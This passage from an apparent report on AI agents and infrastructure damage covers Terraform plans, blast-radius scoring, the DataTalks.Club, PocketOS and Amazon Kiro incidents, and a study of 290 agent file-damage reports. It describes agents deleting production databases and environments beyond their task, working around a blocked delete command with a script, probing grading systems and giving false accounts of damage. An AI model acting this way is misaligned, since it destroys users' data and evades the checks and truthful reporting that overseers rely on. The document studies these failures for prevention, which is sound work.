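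In this case, the agent replaced an entire file and applied the result to the live system, although the file was the Terraform state rather than the configuration. The agent clearly had an incomplete view of the infrastructure at the start, when the state was empty. That it still had one at the end is partly an inference. It presumably still treated the state as a list of duplicates when it ran the destroy command, but neither account makes clear whether it looked at the file after unpacking the archive.

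*Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) compared four prototype agents that managed virtual machines and concluded that access to the cloud's current state is important for tasks that modify existing resources. The study was small and preliminary.

### How Terraform decides what to create and destroy

Terraform works from the configuration, the state file and the real resources. According to *Command*, documentation from Terraform's maker, HashiCorp, `terraform plan` first reads the current settings of existing resources to bring the state up to date. It then compares the configuration with the state and proposes changes that would make the real resources match the configuration.

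HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that in the first step, Terraform looks up only the resources in its state and doesn't search the cloud account for others. Combined with the rules in HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, this gives the following outcomes.

| In the configuration? | In the state? | What Terraform plans |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Create the resource |
| No | Yes | Destroy it |
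| Yes, with changed settings | Yes | Update it, or destroy and re-create it if an update is impossible |
| No | No | Nothing, even if the resource exists |

Suppose the shop's Terraform file has three entries: a server called `web`, a database called `orders` and a storage bucket called `receipts`. All three exist and appear in the state, so a plan would propose no changes. If an agent rewrites the file and leaves out the database, the plan includes this:

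```
# aws_db_instance.orders will be destroyed
# (because aws_db_instance.orders is not in configuration)

Plan: 0 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

This is much more informative than the rewritten file, because it names the database and gives the reason for its deletion.

Now suppose that the file is complete and the state is missing:

```
# aws_instance.web will be created
# aws_db_instance.orders will be created
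# aws_s3_bucket.receipts will be created

Plan: 3 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

Applying this plan wouldn't delete anything, as the zero at the end indicates, but it would try to create resources that already exist. Some attempts would probably fail because cloud providers require unique names for certain resources, and the rest would produce duplicates. Terraform would record the duplicates in a new state file, while the original resources kept running without any record. DataTalks.Club was in roughly this position when Grigorev stopped the first run.

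If both the block and the state were missing, the plan wouldn't mention the database at all.

Terraform counts a replacement as one addition and one deletion, which is easy to misread. In HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, a changed input value forces Terraform to replace a randomly generated name, and the plan ends with "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy". Replacing a random name does little harm, but replacing a database gives the shop a new, empty one.

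`terraform destroy` takes its list of deletions from the state. It normally prints the list, warns that "There is no undo" and waits for someone to type `yes`. Grigorev's timeline describes the destroy command as auto-approved, so Terraform didn't wait for confirmation.

Even a careful reader might have had trouble telling from that list whether Terraform would destroy the duplicates or production. Both came from the same configuration, so Terraform would have used the same names for them, such as `aws_vpc.main` for the network. The AWS identifiers would have differed, and the length of the list might have too, because Grigorev had stopped the first run early. If that run had stopped before creating a database, a database on the list would have been a strong warning.

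HashiCorp recommends saving a plan to a file and applying that file, so that Terraform makes only the changes that someone reviewed. Terraform doesn't ask for confirmation when it applies a saved plan, so someone has to review the plan before applying it.

### Estimating the blast radius by hand

A plan lists the resources that Terraform will change, but deleting one resource can break others that the plan doesn't list. The blast radius is everything that would be harmed if the change went wrong. Amazon has used the phrase "high blast radius" about its own outages. An engineer or a program can estimate the blast radius in four steps.

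1. List every resource that the plan would delete or replace.
2. Add everything that relies on those resources, then everything that relies on those, and so on.
3. Mark whatever nobody could restore from the configuration, which mostly means stored data.
4. Compare the result with a limit that the team set beforehand, and stop if the change exceeds it.

Here is a larger version of the shop, with ten resources.

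| Resource | Relies directly on | Holds data |
|---|---|---|
| `network` | nothing | No |
| `subnet` | `network` | No |
| `firewall` | `network` | No |
| `orders-db` | `subnet`, `firewall` | Yes |
| `pdf-bucket` | nothing | Yes |
| `web` | `subnet`, `orders-db` | No |
| `payments` | `subnet`, `orders-db` | No |
| `receipts` | `subnet`, `orders-db`, `pdf-bucket` | No |
| `balancer` | `web`, `payments` | No |
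| `dns` | `balancer` | No |

An agent rewrites the entry for `orders-db` and drops a setting that AWS can change only by building a new database. The plan has one addition and one deletion. The first step therefore finds one resource, `orders-db`. Three programs rely on it directly: `web`, `payments` and `receipts`. The load balancer, which distributes visitors between servers, relies on two of those, and the DNS record relies on the load balancer. The total is

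1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6 of the 10 resources.

Five of the six resources hold no data and would work again once the database was back. The sixth is the database, which would need to be restored from a backup.

Suppose the team's rule is to stop if a change would delete stored data or harm more than three resources. Applied to several plans, it gives these results:

| Plan | Resources harmed | Data lost | Result |
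|---|---|---|---|
| Replace `orders-db` | 6 | Yes | Stop |
| Delete `pdf-bucket` | 2 | Yes | Stop |
| Delete `web` | 3 | No | Continue |
| Delete `dns` | 1 | No | Continue |
| Destroy everything | 10 | Yes | Stop |
| Create all ten again because the state is missing | 0 | No | Continue |

The rule catches the replaced database, which someone skimming a plan could easily miss. It also catches the bucket, which would have looked safe from the count alone. But it lets through the deletion of `dns`, which would stop customers from reaching the shop, because no resource in the table relies on the DNS record and customers aren't resources. A team could fix this by marking a few resources as critical regardless of the count.

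The plan made without the state file also passes, which is a more basic problem. The estimate starts from the plan's deletions, and this plan has none because Terraform has no record of anything to delete. A second limit, on unexpected additions, would help. Grigorev expected five or six new resources and got about a hundred, so even a generous limit would have stopped the first run.

### Tools that calculate a score

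A tutorial for Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that checks planned actions against written rules, scores the blast radius of a Terraform plan, meaning how much damage it could do. Deleting a server adds 10 points, and creating or changing one adds 1. Deleting an autoscaling group (a set of servers that grows and shrinks with demand) adds 100. The rule automatically approves a plan that scores below 30 and doesn't touch access permissions, so it would approve two server deletions but not three.

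The tutorial gives points to only those two types of resource, so a plan that deleted only a database would score 0 and pass. This is a teaching example, but a team that copied it would have to remember to add every important type, and would get no error if it forgot one. It would be safer to give any unlisted type a score high enough to require a review.

Spacelift, which sells a service for running Terraform, publishes a sample rule that warns when a plan has more than 50 changes. The rule would have flagged Grigorev's first plan, but a warning probably wouldn't have helped, because the agent was already applying the plan while he was still taking in the number of changes. The rule would have had to block the run instead of only warning him.

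Other products follow dependencies, as in the second step above. Harness, which sells deployment software, runs a dependency analysis after each plan and has a language model assign a risk score from 1 to 10. Overmind maps dependencies inside an AWS account, including resources that Terraform doesn't manage, such as a reporting tool that a colleague set up by hand to read from `orders-db`. HashiCorp has started offering some customers a live graph of this kind, called Infragraph. These descriptions come from the companies themselves and don't establish how often the tools are right.

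The most detailed published test is of a system called GuardedAct, which Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, built to check repairs that a language model proposes during an outage. It simulates each repair on a simplified copy of the system and calculates

B = sum of w × p

over all services within three steps of the target in the dependency graph. Here w is a service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p is the fraction of the simulated minute during which the service was unusually slow or returned too many errors.

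Take a restart of `orders-db`, with invented numbers. If `web` has a weight of 0.9 and is degraded for half of the minute, `payments` has 0.3 and is also degraded for half, and `receipts` has 0.1 and is degraded for a fifth, then

B = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.62.

GuardedAct then combines this with a reversibility score, r, to decide whether to act without a human:

confidence = 1 − (B ÷ largest B among the proposed repairs) × (1 − r).

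GuardedAct carries out the repair if the confidence is at least 0.6. Restarts have an r of 0.1. If the database restart had the largest B of the proposals, its confidence would be 1 − 1 × 0.9 = 0.1, so GuardedAct would ask a person.

The researchers ran 500 trials on a demonstration social network, causing faults such as a memory leak or a wrong setting. When the model acted directly, it degraded 25.6% of the services that had been healthy. With GuardedAct, it degraded 5.2%, and the share of successful recoveries rose from 64% to 87.4%. GuardedAct sent 35% of actions to a person. A simpler version, which ran no simulation and only restricted the model to five types of action, degraded 14.2%, so it achieved more than half of the reduction in damage.

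Rolling back a configuration has an r of 0.9, so the formula can never give it a confidence below 0.9, however large B is. At the default limit, GuardedAct would always carry out a rollback without asking. This is risky because an old configuration can lack services that engineers have added since, and restoring it in a declarative system could delete them. The score is also relative to the worst proposal, so a restart with 40% of that proposal's blast radius gets 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64 and passes, even if both would be terrible.

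None of the five permitted actions deletes data, so the experiment can't show how well such a score would protect a database. Cai and colleagues also note that the calculation assumes a complete dependency graph.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on broader infrastructure work, using 18 combinations of model and harness on 12 tasks, with three attempts at each. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the repair worked, but only 38.9% of the checks on whether they had cleaned up afterwards, mostly because they left things behind. The DataTalks.Club incident also went wrong during clean-up, but there Claude Code deleted too much.

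A language model reviewed the benchmark's 16,511 recorded commands and flagged 27 as dangerous, including destructive shortcuts and attempts to probe the grading system. That is about one in 600 commands, or an average of one for every 24 of the 648 scheduled attempts. The rate per attempt is more worrying for a team that gives an agent several jobs a day.

### Plans that nobody reads

Errors in the Terraform state carry over into the plan, and from there into any score based on it. Looking up thousands of resources is slow, so HashiCorp says that many large users switch off the lookup and treat the saved state as the true record. The plan then misses anything that has changed in the cloud since the state was last updated.

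Alsaid and colleagues found that many model-written security repairs couldn't produce a usable plan. They recommend requiring a plan for every repair that touches permissions or networks, and rejecting any repair that fails to produce one. This seems sensible for agents in general, because a team that can't see what a change would destroy has no basis for approving it.

Someone still has to read the plan, even when it is correct. Spacelift compares long plans to long code reviews, in which people miss things, and Grigorev admits that he let the agent run plans he would otherwise have checked by hand. There is little direct evidence on how often people approve plans without reading them, but sorting the changes by importance should help.

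Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, tried this on drift, meaning differences between the declared configuration and the real resources. The tool uses more than 60 rules to sort changes into four severity levels. Across more than 150 AWS projects, filtering by severity cut the number of alerts by 73% and kept 94% of security-relevant changes. The filter would have hidden the other 6%, so this kind of filter is better for ranking changes than for hiding them. It is also unclear whether the figures carry over from drift to plans.

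For agents, the simplest version is probably a plan that starts by listing the name and AWS identifier of each data-holding resource it would delete or replace.

### PocketOS, where the agent had no plan at all

Terraform at least offers a preview. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, with a single call that offered no preview. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, identifies the agent as Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6.

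According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the production database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. AI Incident Database reports that the agent used an access token with broad permissions. Particle News reports that Railway's interface didn't require confirmation or limit the token to one environment.

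When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied "I guessed instead of verifying" and said it hadn't read Railway's documentation on how volumes work across environments, according to The Tech Outlook. As with the "deprecated" commands in the Makefile, a model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence about why it acted, but the outcome fits a wrong guess about scope. The agent could have found the production database in the first step of a blast radius estimate, by looking up which environments used the volume.

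PocketOS relied on a three-month-old backup until Railway restored the data from its own off-site copies. Railway has since introduced delayed deletion, which gives people time to object.

### Deletion protection and its gaps

Both companies recovered because their provider had kept a copy that the customer couldn't see. Neither could have counted on this. Terraform and AWS have two settings that would have made the DataTalks.Club deletion much harder.

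The `prevent_destroy` setting in a resource's Terraform configuration makes Terraform reject any plan that would destroy the resource, so `terraform destroy` fails with an error. With AWS's deletion protection enabled, AWS refuses to delete the database, whichever program sends the request.

Terraform reads `prevent_destroy` from the configuration and doesn't keep a copy in the state. If an agent's incomplete rewrite drops the whole entry for the database, `prevent_destroy` goes with it, and HashiCorp confirms that Terraform will then destroy the real database. AWS's deletion protection setting is stored with the database, so it remains in place even if the entry is dropped.

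| What happens | `prevent_destroy` | AWS deletion protection |
|---|---|---|
| Someone runs `terraform destroy` on a complete configuration | Stops the whole command | Saves the database, but not necessarily the servers |
| A rewrite drops the database's entry | No effect | Saves the database |
| A rewrite keeps the entry but drops the protective line | No longer protects it | Terraform switches it off |
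| An agent deletes the database with AWS's own tools | No effect | Saves it, unless the agent switches protection off first |

The third row follows from a default setting. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, deletion protection is on by default for databases created in the web console. For databases created through Terraform, the reference published by OpenFabr lists the default as off. If a rewrite loses the line that turns protection on, Terraform should switch it off, and the plan would show this as one harmless-looking change. That change would not delete anything, but a later mistake could then delete the database.

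In the HashiCorp forum thread *Prevent_destroy with apply*, nurhun asked how to protect critical resources by any means and was told that the only sure way is a rule in an external system. Giving an agent an AWS account without permission to switch off protection or delete databases would meet that standard. Grigorev came to a similar view. He mentions a post about an agent that wrote a Python script to delete something after its delete command was blocked. The anecdote is second-hand, but it illustrates why limiting what an agent can reach is safer than blocking particular commands.

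### Remote state and separate backups

By default, Terraform keeps its state in a file on the computer where it runs, according to HashiCorp's *State*. The company recommends remote storage, where everyone works from the same state and a lock can prevent two people from running Terraform at once. Grigorev moved his state to S3, AWS's file storage. If the state had been there in February, Terraform would have found it from the new computer and wouldn't have created the duplicates.

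Remote state does not limit what a destroy command can remove, though, and it makes the list of production resources available on every computer with access. The size of the disaster depended more on what the state covered. Grigorev kept development and production in one state, so one command could remove both. He has since put the second project in its own Terraform project, as Claude Code had suggested, but kept the same AWS account because separate accounts seemed too much work for one person.

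The backups were lost because of another default. AWS lets customers choose whether to keep automated backups when they delete a database, though Grigorev concluded that it deletes them along with the database. Terraform requests their deletion unless configured otherwise. In GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*, an engineer who proposed changing this behavior called it surprising and worried that people would discover it at the worst possible time.

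Retained automated backups still expire on their normal schedule, according to AWS's *Retaining automated backups*. With a seven-day schedule, a team that noticed the loss of a rarely used database after ten days would have no automated backups left. A final snapshot, which AWS can take just before the deletion, doesn't expire, and AWS also keeps manual snapshots. DataTalks.Club recovered its data through AWS support, which may be possible for up to six days.

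Grigorev now exports the database to S3 every night, outside Terraform's control, and keeps older versions in case someone deletes a file. He also described a nightly restore test, in which a script builds a new database from the latest backup at about 3 am and runs a simple query to check that it works. The script then stops the new database and deletes the previous day's copy. This test catches backups that can't be restored and leaves a recent copy ready to start. The script needs permission to delete databases, but that permission should cover only these copies.

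Grigorev wrote in his account of the incident that agents no longer run his Terraform commands. An agent can generate a plan, but he reads it and runs the commands himself.

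## The Amazon outages and the dispute over whether AI caused them

Grigorev and Crane both publicly described how an agent had deleted their data. Amazon has said much less about outages involving its own AI tools, and it denies that AI caused them. In December 2025, an agent reportedly chose to delete and rebuild a live system at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several outages in a week, one of which involved bad advice from an AI tool. Nobody has reported a truncated read in either case.

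### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, the service AWS customers use to see their spending, went down in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. Rosner-Uddin (2026), in *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, reported for the Financial Times that the outage lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, AWS's coding agent, make changes. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

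An environment is roughly everything a service runs on, such as its servers, databases and settings. Rebuilding one is an ordinary repair, and in a test environment it is often the quickest way to clear a fault. Terraform also rebuilds a single resource when it can't update it. In production, customers lose the service until the rebuild is finished, unless the replacement is ready before the old version is removed. Terraform's `create_before_destroy` setting makes it create the replacement first. It is unclear which order Kiro followed, or why the outage lasted so long.

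Amazon published a rebuttal that GeekWire called unusually pointed. The table compares the newspaper's account with what Amazon told reporters and wrote in its post.

| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What Kiro did | Chose to delete and recreate the environment | No description |
| Cause | Engineers let the agent work without intervention | User error: a misconfigured role gave an engineer too many permissions |
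| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Extent | One system used by customers | One service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Second outage | Involved Amazon Q Developer, an older AI assistant | Did not affect AWS |
| Basis | Unnamed employees and other people familiar with the matter | The company's own statements |

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon's post doesn't mention the deletion, which is the most important claim. Amazon is right that the event was small, since customers in one region lost only a tool for looking at their bills. Rosner-Uddin reports that there is an internal postmortem, which would probably settle what Kiro did, but it isn't public.

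The details of the second outage are less clear. Amazon first told the Financial Times that both incidents were user error and that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its post, it then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. A second incident evidently occurred, and the disagreement is about which part of Amazon it affected.

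The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives 15 December as an approximate date, and its automatic classifier lists AI as the main cause. That label is not independent evidence that AI was the cause, because the entry draws on the same press coverage and Amazon's reply.

This case documents one of the four steps in the accident, a harmful change to a live system. The unnamed sources are the only evidence of a complete replacement, in this case of an environment rather than a file. It is unclear what information Kiro had about the environment beforehand.

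### Permissions that pass from engineer to agent

Employees told Rosner-Uddin that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. This kind of inheritance is simple to set up:

1. An engineer signs in under a role, which is a named set of permissions.
2. The engineer starts an agent, and the agent's commands carry the engineer's credentials.
3. For each command, the cloud checks whether the role allows it. The check takes no account of whether a person or a model composed the command.

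If the role is too broad, the agent's access is too. An engineer might have permission to delete a production environment for years without using it or even knowing about it, but an agent looking for a way to fix a fault may try deleting one within hours.

Amazon says that Kiro requests authorisation by default before taking any action, and that users configure which actions it can take. This prompt is separate from the role's permissions, so the misconfigured role explains why AWS accepted the deletion but not why the prompt didn't prevent it. Perhaps the engineer had switched prompts off for this kind of action, or saw one and approved it, but Amazon hasn't said.

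Even when the prompt works, it goes only to the person who started the agent. Two-person approval also requires a colleague to review a change before it reaches production. Rosner-Uddin reports that this approval would normally have been required, but that the engineers in both incidents didn't need it. Afterwards AWS introduced staff training and "mandatory peer review for production access". It is unclear from this wording whether a colleague reviews every change or only the request for access.

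The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that adding these safeguards afterwards is hard to reconcile with the claim of user error. That argument isn't convincing, because a second reviewer guards against a person's mistakes as much as an agent's.

By June 2026, Amazon was giving each agent its own identity, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. Its logs now record that an agent acted on behalf of an engineer, instead of recording only the engineer. Amazon also limits agents in three layers: fixed rules against destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and a narrower policy generated for each task.

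Suppose an engineer asks an agent to scale the shop's `web` service from three copies to five, and that an action goes ahead only if every layer permits it. The settings below are invented.

| Action | Engineer's role | Agent's maximum | Policy for this task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read production settings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Change the number of copies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
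| Delete a test environment | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Delete the production environment | Yes | No | No | Refused |

When the agent inherits the engineer's permissions, only the engineer's role applies, and all four actions go through. The layers don't depend on the agent's judgement, but someone has to set them correctly, and in December the role was set incorrectly.

### Four outages in a week

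In the second case, Amazon's retail website and shopping app failed for nearly six hours on 5 March 2026. Customers couldn't complete purchases, see their account details or check prices. Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment". Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, counts four high-severity incidents on the retail site that week.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the site's infrastructure, turned a regular weekly meeting into a detailed review. Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" in recent months. The note listed "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also cited new uses of generative AI for which safeguards weren't yet fully established. The note didn't specify the incidents, so it doesn't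 show that AI contributed to the six-hour outage.

Citing the Financial Times, which had seen both versions, Roytburg writes that someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The removal could mean that Amazon was hiding an embarrassing finding, or that it had found the first draft was wrong.

Amazon responded that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon doesn't identify the outage. It maintains that the cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems let a user error have a broader impact than they should have. This last point is consistent with the note's remark about blast radius.

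If the engineer was following an AI tool's bad advice, the cause seems at least partly related to AI. Amazon may think that an engineer who read the outdated page directly would have made the same mistake. But readers can often tell that a wiki page is old from the date of its last edit or the name of a system that no longer exists, and an AI tool's answer may omit those clues. The word "inferred" also suggests that the tool went beyond what the page stated.

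Outdated information therefore played a part, but reading more of the page or checking its version might not have helped, because the tool may well have had the latest version of a page that nobody had updated. The advice needed to be checked against the live system.

*‘We may be flying blind’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon's own scientists found a similar problem in agents. In their research, agents that reasoned for a long time without checking their environment formed assumptions that drifted from its real state, then issued commands based on those assumptions. AWS's Anoop Deoras recommends a sandbox where an agent can test an idea and fail safely before it touches production, but a sandbox built from the same outdated wiki would repeat the error.

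### Senior sign-off and the limits of approval

The Financial Times also reported that, according to the briefing note, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. The note may have described a plan that Amazon dropped, but Amazon didn't explain the difference in its reply. According to Roytburg's account of CNBC's reporting, Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. The only measure Amazon confirms is an update to its internal guidance.

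A sign-off rule might not have caught the wiki mistake. The engineer acted on advice, and a reviewer may have seen an ordinary change with no sign that AI was involved. A rule based on how much damage a change could do would be easier to apply and would also cover mistakes made without AI.

Eric Brandwine, a senior Amazon security engineer, doubts that repeated human approval works at all. According to The Next Web, he told The Register that people who are repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions do a good job at first but soon do a poor one, much as hospital staff stop responding to false alarms. He argues from experience, without measurements, but his point seems right for an agent that asks permission for 200 small commands. It applies less to a colleague who reviews one finished change.

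Giving agents work that is mostly reading also reduces the number of approvals. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the Kiro team uses an agent to diagnose faults in its own production service. Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, and the rest can wait for approval, so an investigation with 100 calls would need about three approvals. In one case, the agent posted a diagnosis less than 14 minutes after an alarm, and the engineer on duty only had to decide how to respond.

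Amazon has also changed what it rewards. At the time of the Kiro outage, its target was for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least weekly. Some employees reportedly ran agents on pointless tasks to climb KiroRank, an internal leaderboard, which Amazon shut down on 29 May 2026. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company's guidelines for engineers now put results for customers ahead of how much AI they use. There is no evidence that the earlier pressure to use AI contributed to either set of outages.

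### Whether any tool could have done it

Amazon's main defence of Kiro is that the same issue could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. This is true as a claim about permissions, because an engineer or a script with the same role could also have deleted the environment.

But a script deletes an environment only if someone has written that command into it, whereas an agent can choose deletion by itself while doing a different task. Brandwine describes an agent that is asked to upgrade a database and becomes fixated on deleting and recreating it. If told that it lacks permission, it looks for another way to do the same thing, like the agent in Grigorev's second-hand story. Brandwine says, without giving figures, that explaining the reason, such as the harm to production, works dramatically better.

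People make such choices too, but an engineer who works on a service usually knows that customers are using it. So if the Financial Times' sources are right, the deletion resulted from both the role's permissions and the agent's choice. Amazon's description of it as "user error, not AI error" leaves out the agent's choice. Amazon's emphasis still makes sense for prevention, because tighter permissions limit the damage whether a person or an agent makes the mistake.

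Outages from configuration changes were already common before agents had much access to production. The table lists four from late 2025, based on *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) and a notice from Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. Neither source attributes any of them to AI.

| Outage | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, 19 October | Two copies of a DNS program applied their plans in the wrong order | Nearly 3 hours for the main database service, about 14 for others |
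| Azure Front Door, 29 October | Valid customer settings passed through two versions of the control system | 8.5 hours |
| Cloudflare, 18 November | A change to database permissions made a generated file too large | Nearly 6 hours |
| Cloudflare, 5 December | Configuration changes meant to protect against a security flaw | About 25 minutes |

The AWS outage began with a lost update and ended in a deletion. One copy of the program stalled while holding an old plan, and another copy applied a newer one. The first copy then resumed and overwrote the newer plan with the old one. The second copy, while cleaning up, deleted the record that had just gone live. Ordinary automation produced much the same sequence as an agent writing from a stale copy, and the resulting outage was far larger than the Kiro outage.

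paddo cautions against blaming configuration alone, because in each of the first three outages the change set off an existing software defect. Configuration changes are dangerous partly because they often reach the whole network faster than new code does. IncidentHub's *Major Cloud Outages of 2025* notes that Azure's protection system blocked further changes once the damage became visible, but by then the servers had already processed the bad settings.

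Cloudflare has since built Snapstone, a system that packages a configuration change and releases it gradually while checking the network's health. This limits the damage if the change can run on a small part of the network first. It would help less against an agent that deletes a region's only copy of an environment, because there is no smaller part to try the deletion on.

Large outages can also start without a configuration change. On 12 November 2026, email and other Microsoft 365 services failed around the world. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the failure to a hidden Windows defect that surfaced when planned maintenance, redirected traffic and peak demand coincided. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that Microsoft ruled out AI agents as a cause. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major outages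 mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems.

### Whether AI makes failures more frequent

A long list of outages without AI shows that AI isn't necessary for such failures. It can't show whether AI makes them more likely, which depends on two numbers:

expected failures = number of changes × share of changes that fail.

Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Even if that is correct, AI tools could still lead to more incidents by increasing the number of changes. A team that makes 1,000 changes a month, one in 500 of which causes an incident, has two incidents a month. If agents let it make 3,000 changes a month at the same incident rate, it has six.

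The number of changes is rising in some places. The hosting company Vercel said in June 2026 that agents triggered more than half of its roughly six million daily deployments, up from under 3% six months earlier. These deployments include previews that never reach customers, as paddo points out.

Evidence on the share that fails is weaker, and much of it comes from companies with something to sell.

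- New Relic, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 200 engineering leaders in June 2026. AI-generated code looked better than human-written code at review to 94% of them, but 78% reported more production incidents traceable to it.
- Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, analysed data from 22,000 developers. Incidents per code change rose by 242.7% on teams that used AI heavily, and changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%.
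- CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, examined 470 open-source changes. It found an average of 10.83 issues in AI-generated ones and 6.45 in human ones. An issue found in review is far from an outage, though.
- Google's DORA research for 2025 linked AI adoption to faster delivery but less stable software. Google sells AI tools itself, so this finding at least runs against its commercial interest.

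The Faros figure means 3.4 times as many incidents per change, but AI may not be the cause. Teams that adopt AI heavily may also be growing faster, changing riskier systems or recording incidents more carefully. paddo notes that neither Faros nor New Relic matched individual reviewed changes with later failures. None of the four results separates out infrastructure configuration.

Woodruff cites a tracker of 63 significant outages at AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare since 2020, most of which began with a change. Nineteen happened in 2026, by mid-November, compared with about seven a year from 2020 to 2025. Some of the increase may come from better record-keeping, and the counts don't settle whether AI caused any of the outages.

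Woodruff expects AI to make outages more common but concedes that nobody can point to one caused by AI-written code. Amazon likewise says that AI-written code did not cause its March incidents. Neither statement covers an agent that deletes an environment or an engineer who follows bad advice from AI, the two ways in which AI reportedly contributed to outages at Amazon.

A better test would compare similar changes to similar systems, some made by agents and some by people, and count how many of each led to an incident. Amazon is well placed to do this now that its logs identify the agent behind each action.

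## A study of 290 reports of file damage by agents, and a filesystem that holds changes for review

Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public bug reports of file damage by agents, then built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The reports can show what agents do to files when something goes wrong, but not how often agents' changes cause incidents, which Amazon's logs may eventually show. Most of the reports concern files on developers' own computers, so they are better evidence about the first two steps of the accident, the incomplete view and the complete replacement, than about live systems.

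### How the researchers collected and labelled the reports

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and involve 13 harnesses. Most (205) are GitHub issues. The rest come from social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and the National Vulnerability Database (11), a US government catalogue of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

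The study classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits that demonstrate an attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. The damage figures come from the 207 incidents and exploits, so they mix accidents with attacks that security researchers set up. This probably makes leaked passwords look more common than they are in everyday use.

The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to define their categories. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its work and refined the definitions. They don't report how often the agent agreed with them. The latest version of the paper counts 218 reports in which the harness contributed to the problem, while YoloFS's *Study breakdown*, a web page based on an earlier version, counts 226, so some of the categories were evidently hard to define. The figures on damage hardly changed between the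 two versions.

| Question | Reports with a known answer | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | 207 | Wrote to files 44%, deleted 39%, read or leaked secrets 17% |
| How did it react? | 152 | Carried on 68%, apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When did the user notice? | 201 | Immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Could anyone undo the damage? | 180 | Easily 31%, with effort 29%, only partly 17%, not at all 23% |

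So 40% of the damage was at least partly permanent. The share is probably somewhat lower for overwritten files alone, because the 40% includes leaked credentials, which nobody can take back.

The sample is also self-selected. People who recover a file with one Git command rarely write about it, and people who never notice a loss can't report it. The sample therefore probably overrepresents permanent damage, and it underrepresents late detection, the fourth step of the accident. The 8% of users who never noticed the damage appear only because security researchers reported their cases.

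The study also cannot give a rate per session, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Gemini for 32, but this could reflect how many people use each product and where they complain. One user filing several reports can also affect the counts. Three reports about damage to a project log in Gemini CLI have GitHub issue numbers within 50 of each other, so they may come from the same person.

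### Rewrites that lost the rest of the file

The study has no category for truncated reads. The closest is a group of 28 reports, about 10% of the total, in which the user's instructions had dropped out of the context window, for example when the harness compacted a long session. In one, the agent then broke the user's rules on Git and rewrote the project's history. These agents had lost instructions rather than part of a file, although compaction can remove both.

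However, Zhong and colleagues list every report with a one-line description. At least 12 of these describe an agent replacing a whole file and losing its contents. The table shows six of them.

| Harness | What happened | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Wrote fragments of large files over the originals | Truncated reads |
| Gemini CLI | Overwrote a project log and destroyed its history | Context compression |
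| Gemini CLI | Rewrote a file with wrong or incomplete content | Fallback after a failed edit |
| Claude Code | Dropped the table of contents from a backup file | Whole-file write used in place of an edit |
| Codex | Replaced a 20,000-line file with a snippet | None |
| Cline | Replaced a file of credentials with a single variable | None |

The first row is the failure in the 3,000-line example. The agent then tried to recover with `git checkout`, which made the loss worse, presumably because it restored the last committed version and discarded later work. Only one of the 12 descriptions gives a truncated read as the cause. That count may be too low, because users see the damaged file but often don't see the text the harness gave the model.

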